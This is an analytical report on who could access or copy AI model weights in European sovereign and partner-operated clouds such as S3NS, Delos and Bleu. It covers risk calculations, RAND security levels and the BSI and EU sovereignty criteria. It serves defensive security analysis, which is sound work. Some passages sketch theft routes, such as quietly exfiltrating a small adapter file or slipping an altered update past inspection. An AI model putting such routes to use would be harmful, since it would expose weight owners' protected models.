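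| Azure in Germany, 2016–2021 | Microsoft (D) | Microsoft, supervised by T-Systems (D) | Unclear | – | Jointly by login (D), alone by update (I) | Alone, if T-Systems staff gave themselves access (I) |
| S3NS | Google (D) | S3NS (D) | S3NS (D) | Google, planned (D) | Jointly: an altered update must pass S3NS's inspection (I) | Alone (I) |
| Oracle Alloy at du | Oracle (D) | du and Oracle (D) | Unclear | – | Alone (I) | Alone, if du controls the servers (I) |
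| Delos | Microsoft (D) | Arvato, for Delos (D) | Delos and Arvato (I) | OpenAI, planned (I) | Jointly: an altered update must pass the German audit (I) | Alone (I) |
| Bleu | Microsoft (D) | Bleu (D) | Bleu (I) | – | Jointly, if Bleu inspects updates (I) | Alone (I) |
| Core42 on Azure | Microsoft (D) | Microsoft (I) | Microsoft (I) | OpenAI (I) | Alone (I) | Not at all, unless Insight can change access rights (I) |
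| Azure in Europe with an outside supervisor | Microsoft (D) | Microsoft (D) | Microsoft (I) | OpenAI (I) | Alone (I) | Not at all (I) |
| AWS European Sovereign Cloud | Amazon (D) | Amazon's European company (D) | The same company (I) | Amazon, planned (D) | Alone (I) | Alone, but it belongs to Amazon (I) |
| Google Distributed Cloud, connected | Google (D) | Google (D) | Google (I) | Google (D) | Alone (I) | Not at all, short of an attack on the chips (I) |
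| Google Distributed Cloud, air-gapped, outside operator | Google (D) | The outside operator (D) | Unclear | Google (D) | Jointly: somebody on site must carry the files out (I) | Alone, if it controls the key system (I) |

The last two columns are almost entirely inference. The companies publish who runs the machines but seldom who could copy a model from them.

On an ordinary machine, a local operator with full control can nearly always act alone. Whether the technology owner can too depends on the arrangement. Google would have to get an altered update past S3NS, whereas Oracle's engineers can log in to an Alloy region to repair it. S3NS therefore replaces Google as the one company able to act alone. If du's staff control the servers, both du and Oracle could act alone.

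The table counts companies rather than people. S3NS has far fewer employees than Google, so replacing Google with S3NS may reduce the number of people with access, even though the number of companies stays the same.

### Four kinds of weights

Custody is simplest for open weights. RAND leaves them out of its security advice because securing particular copies of a model that anyone can download has no value. A customer would still want to know that nobody had altered its copy.

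Sovereign clouds are best suited to protecting a customer's own fine-tuned model, meaning an existing model that the customer has trained further on its own material. Suppose a ministry fine-tunes an open model on its internal files. It has reason to keep the new weights secret, since models can sometimes reproduce passages from their training data. In Google's public cloud, Google could access the weights on its own. If the ministry moves them to S3NS and deletes the old copy, S3NS can access them on its own and Google can't. There is still one company with that ability, but it is now a French company that the ministry presumably trusts more than the American one.

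The size of the files may not protect the ministry, though. Some fine-tuning methods leave the original weights unchanged and store the changes in a separate file called an adapter, often no larger than a few hundred megabytes. A thief could combine a stolen adapter with the public model. A 200-megabyte adapter would cross a 10-gigabit link in 0.16 seconds, and the transfer would be too small to stand out. The file could also be split across 20 of Oracle's support attachments.

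The partner model adds a party when the weights belong to the technology owner's own closed model. No outside company can reach Gemini's weights while Google keeps them in its own cloud. If Google put them on an ordinary PREMI3NS machine, S3NS would be the first outside company able to reach them.

The number of outside companies to trust starts higher for a third company's closed model. A laboratory that already rents machines from Google has to trust one. Adding a copy at S3NS raises that to two, because Google can still reach the copy in its public cloud.

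| Weights | Outside companies able to act alone, Google's public cloud only | After the move to S3NS or the extra copy there | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | None, nothing is secret | None | No change |
| Customer's own fine-tuned model, moved | 1: Google | 1: S3NS | Exchange |
| Google's closed model, extra copy | 0 | 1: S3NS | One more |
| Third company's closed model, extra copy | 1: Google | 2: Google and S3NS | One more |

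If the old copy remains, a partner-operated cloud adds parties rather than replacing existing ones. A ministry can move its only copy, but a laboratory is unlikely to withdraw a model from its main cloud to serve one foreign government. The laboratory therefore has to count the companies at all its hosts.

A weight owner can again remove S3NS from the parties able to access the weights by releasing its key only to attested machines, though attacks on the chips would remain possible. A ministry could do this for its own model, just as Google could for Gemini.

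Fine-tuning a closed model makes the number of parties less clear, because the tuned weights contain most of what the laboratory wants to protect. The laboratory will want to keep them from both the ministry and the operator, and the ministry will want to keep them from the laboratory if they contain traces of ministry files.

### The risk from one more company

Suppose, for illustration, that each of three companies has a 1 percent chance per year of having the weights exposed by an intruder, a dishonest employee or a government order.

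If compromising any one of the three companies is enough to expose the weights, the weights are safe only when none of the companies is compromised. The chance of that is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99, or 97.03 percent, so the yearly risk is 2.97 percent. With one company the risk would be 1 percent, so each additional company adds almost one percentage point. A laboratory that put copies in ten national clouds, each with a different operator able to act alone, would face a risk of 9.6 percent.

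If at least two of the three companies have to fail in the same year, the risk falls to 0.0298 percent, about a hundredth of the earlier figure. There are three possible pairs, and the chance that a given pair fails while the third company holds is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.99. The total also includes the 0.0001 percent chance that all three fail. This lower risk is why a design in which neither the operator nor the key holder can obtain the weights alone is attractive.

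The low figure assumes that the failures are independent, meaning that trouble at one company doesn't make trouble at the others more likely. That assumption doesn't hold for companies that run the same software. The altered SolarWinds update reached thousands of customers at once, and the faulty check in Microsoft's identity system probably existed in its national clouds too.

Even a small shared weakness makes it more likely that two companies fail together. Suppose each company's risk is still 1 percent a year, but a tenth of it comes from a flaw in software that all three use. That flaw has a 0.1 percent chance of exposing all three in a given year. Including separate failures, the risk that at least two fail is 0.124 percent, about four times the figure for independent companies. The risk that at least one fails drops slightly, to 2.78 percent, because some of the failures now coincide.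 Shared software therefore most weakens designs that rely on two companies not failing together.

A shared update channel has the same effect. If the operator and an outside key holder both install key-management software from the same supplier, an intruder in that supplier's build system could reach both. The laboratory would do better to use a different supplier for its own key system, or at least to build the software from source itself.

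Inspections also fail more than 1 percent of the time. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that someone puts a hidden function into a Google update, and S3NS misses half of such functions. Updates then carry a 0.5 percent risk, and adding the 1 percent risk from S3NS itself brings the total to about 1.5 percent. If S3NS missed only one in ten, the total would be about 1.1 percent. A ministry would be better off with S3NS only if it thought S3NS less likely than Google to be compromised or turned against the ministry.

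### Who says the owner is locked out

The companies that sell these clouds emphasize that the technology owner can't access them. S3NS says this about Google, and Orange says the same about Microsoft at Bleu. Abilian, a French software company that has published unofficial scores for both clouds, agrees that Google has no technical means of accessing data at S3NS. But Abilian relies heavily on S3NS's own announcement, and it also notes that Google controls how the software is built and released.

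Germany's BSI takes a similar view of Delos. In SAP's *From Policy Debate to Practice* (2026), BSI vice president Thomas Caspers, interviewed by the head of SAP's sovereign cloud business, cites Delos as an example of Microsoft technology that a German operator can run securely under German requirements. He was more cautious about some other offerings, including Amazon's European cloud, and said that nobody would be able to run them completely decoupled for years to come, according to heise online's *BSI defines when a cloud is truly sovereign*.

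CISPE, an association of European cloud providers, objects that such arrangements leave Europe dependent on American companies. It was criticizing C3A, a catalog of criteria for cloud autonomy that BSI published in April 2026. According to heise online's *Criticism of BSI framework*, CISPE complains that C3A requires European control of the main provider but lets subcontractors qualify with a registered office in the EU. Providers must analyze the risk of foreign access every year but needn't reduce it. CISPE says large projects such as Delos could meet the demanding rules on storing source code and so entrench the dependence.

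Luise Kranich of BSI answers that complete self-sufficiency is neither possible nor desirable, and that the aim is to make dependence controllable. CISPE's members would gain from stricter rules, but they are right about dependence, and S3NS and BSI don't really deny it.

A cloud can depend on a supplier without giving that supplier access to its files. Delos may need Microsoft's updates for years to stay secure, while Microsoft still has no practical way to copy a file from it. A cloud built entirely on European software would remove the American supplier but not the operator. If one company both wrote the software and ran the machines, as Outscale does in France, no separate operator would inspect its updates.

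### RAND's security levels

Security researchers first consider how many copies of the model weights exist and how many people can access them. RAND's 2024 report advised laboratories to keep all copies on a small number of closely monitored systems and authorize fewer people to access them. It also recommended setting up programs against insider threats and hiring outside teams to simulate attacks.

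RAND based that report partly on interviews with 32 experts, including eight senior security staff at frontier AI companies and six government specialists. It defined five security levels by the attackers that a system can probably stop:

1. amateurs
2. skilled professionals who look for easy targets
3. criminal syndicates and insiders
4. ordinary operations by the most capable state agencies
5. those agencies' top-priority operations

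An operator's administrators have insider access, but the laboratory didn't hire them and can't dismiss them. To reach RAND's security level 3 in a partner-operated cloud, the laboratory would have to defend against them. RAND wrote its measures for AI companies to apply to themselves. If a laboratory uses several hosts, its security is limited by the least secure one.

RAND also observed that most uses of a model don't require anyone to read the full weights, so a laboratory can put them behind a restricted interface. This makes the weights harder to copy for the laboratory's own researchers and the model's customers, but not for an operator's administrators, who work beneath the interface.

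The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) has since developed the highest level into requirements for AI data centers. It has 43 controls in ten families and is meant to protect against nation-states by 2028 or 2029. It begins with buildings, hardware and staff because those take years to plan. A partner's data center built for government records and opened now could be hard to bring up to that standard later.

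The project behind it has more than 50 participants, including AI laboratories, data center operators and chip suppliers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, has called for a national sprint to reach level 5 in the United States. In 2026, RAND extended the levels to cover training methods and other know-how.

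Level 5 designs would confine the weights to an enclave in a single facility and physically limit how fast data can leave it. Delos, by contrast, could have well over a hundred copies of a large model in memory at once.

The advice to keep fewer copies conflicts with putting a copy in every country that wants one. Confidential computing can partly resolve this conflict because it keeps the extra copies encrypted to the people around them. Gekker and colleagues consulted more than 20 leaders and experts from industry and government, who ranked confidential computing fourth among the most important priorities in AI security and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth. Neither was among the six priorities they considered most cost-effective, which suggests that they expect the protection to be expensive.

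### What laboratories require of outside hosts

OpenAI used to give third parties access to its most capable models only through a connection, to keep the weights under control. It described this rule in a 2023 statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, where it also named Microsoft as its technology partner. If OpenAI still followed the rule, Delos could forward questions to a closed model hosted elsewhere but couldn't host one without an exception.

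The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dealt with outside hosts more directly. For models that needed its stricter security standard, it required Anthropic to document how they would meet that standard even in a partner's environment with different safeguards. It did not specify which controls a host would need.

It is unclear what either company now requires in its contracts with hosts. For example, a contract could limit which of an operator's staff can access the servers, without the public learning of the limit.

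Google's requirements for connected Gemini servers are the most concrete public example. They cover the hardware and its connection to Google, but they don't require Google to approve the customer's technicians.

### Whether C3A measures weight protection

BSI's C3A catalog isn't binding, but a government could require it in a tender. It covers six areas, including data, operations and supply chains. It leaves out general security because, as KPMG explains, a provider must already meet C5, BSI's security catalog. C5 should help protect any file in the cloud, including a model, from intruders. C3A adds criteria for independence, some of which would help a weight owner while others could harm it.

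The criterion on external keys is the most useful. arc42's *C3A*, a summary of the catalog, says that customers of rented machines and platforms must be able to manage their encryption keys outside the cloud, or have an equivalent mechanism, and must be able to keep logs that identify access to their data. A laboratory that rented its own machines would be a customer and could use both the keys and the logs. If it instead supplied its model to a service that the operator sold to ministries, the ministries would be the customers, and their keys would protect their files but not the weights.

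The staffing criteria concern loyalty to the host state. According to heise online, one option requires everyone with physical or administrative access to be an EU citizen living in the EU, and a stricter one requires them to live in Germany. Neither limits how many people may have access. Either could also prevent an American laboratory's own engineers from working on the servers that run its model.

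The two aims conflict most over disconnection. The cloud must keep working after the provider cuts its connections to places outside the EU, and the provider must test this every year. Souveraine.tech's *C3A, ou la défiance méthodique* gives the planning period as 90 days. If a laboratory in California released the key each time a server restarted, the model would gradually disappear from the cloud during those 90 days. The test excludes customers' own connections, so a laboratory that rented machines as a customer might keep its link. A laboratory that supplied the operator's AI service probably couldn't, and would have to put a key system in Germany.

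C3A also provides for a state of defence, the German constitution's term for an armed attack. The provider must then be able to hand over operations to the federal authorities, along with the necessary staff and materials. Souveraine.tech lists the source code and administration tools among those materials. The better a provider prepared for this handover, the more easily the state could take control of servers that held unencrypted weights.

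A separate German document, *Requirements for Cloud Platforms in the Federal Administration*, requires that the federal government or its employees operate the cloud and that the cloud not depend on a connection to the vendor. That would remove the private operator, but the administrators would then work for the host state, and the laboratory could no longer release keys from abroad.

C3A therefore measures protection for a customer's data and continuity for the state. It would protect weights only if the laboratory were the customer, and then only in storage. According to *C3A*, a commentary by the security company Link11, BSI has announced certificates but not yet made them available, so no provider has one.

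### What the Commission's scores reward

The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025), part of a tender for cloud services for EU institutions, divides sovereignty into eight weighted objectives. Supply chains count for 20 percent of the score; strategy, operations and technology for 15 percent each; law, security, and data and AI for 10 percent each; and environmental sustainability for 5 percent.

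Each cloud also receives an assurance level from 0 (no sovereignty) to 4 (complete European control). A cloud's overall level is the lowest it receives on any objective, according to the European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework Implementation guidance*. According to the Commission's *Commission advances cloud sovereignty through strategic procurement* (2026), a bid using S3NS reached level 2, the minimum for the tender, while the three other winners reached level 3. Those three develop their own technology.

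None of the 48 criteria mentioned in the European Commission's *Sovereign Cloud Framework explained* (2026) covers the theft of model weights. The closest are under data and AI, where evaluators consider whether the customer alone controls the keys to its data and whether AI models come from Europe and run under European control.

The Commission's guidance partly addresses how many companies have access. The Commission tells evaluators to examine every subcontractor and supplier, and it defines suppliers as companies that never access the infrastructure without the contractor's supervision. That supervision would help protect weights from a technology owner such as Google, but not from the contractor itself.

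Control of the keys makes up only 2 percent of Abilian's total score, as one of five equally weighted factors in the data and AI objective. S3NS and Bleu both get full points for it because, in Abilian's judgment, their customers can hold their own keys and the providers can't read customer data. Abilian assessed Bleu before its October launch. Neither score reflects what an administrator could read from a running machine's memory.

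With the Commission's weights, Abilian's points come to about 64 percent for S3NS and 60 percent for Bleu. The two score the same on data and AI. S3NS leads mainly because Bleu's technology belongs entirely to Microsoft, its documentation and suppliers seem more dependent on foreign companies, and it lacked a French security qualification when Abilian assessed it. An owner of model weights would learn almost nothing from the four-point difference.

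These scores may matter more in future. The Commission has proposed that member states assess sovereignty risks when they buy cloud services for critical public uses, with four levels of sensitivity, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services*.

A provider that tried to raise its score under the Commission's criteria could make the weights less secure. If Google kept the key to Gemini in its own attestation service, S3NS's administrators couldn't decrypt the model, but an evaluator could mark S3NS down for needing a non-European company to keep the service running. Giving S3NS the key would make it look more independent, but would also let its staff decrypt Gemini's weights.
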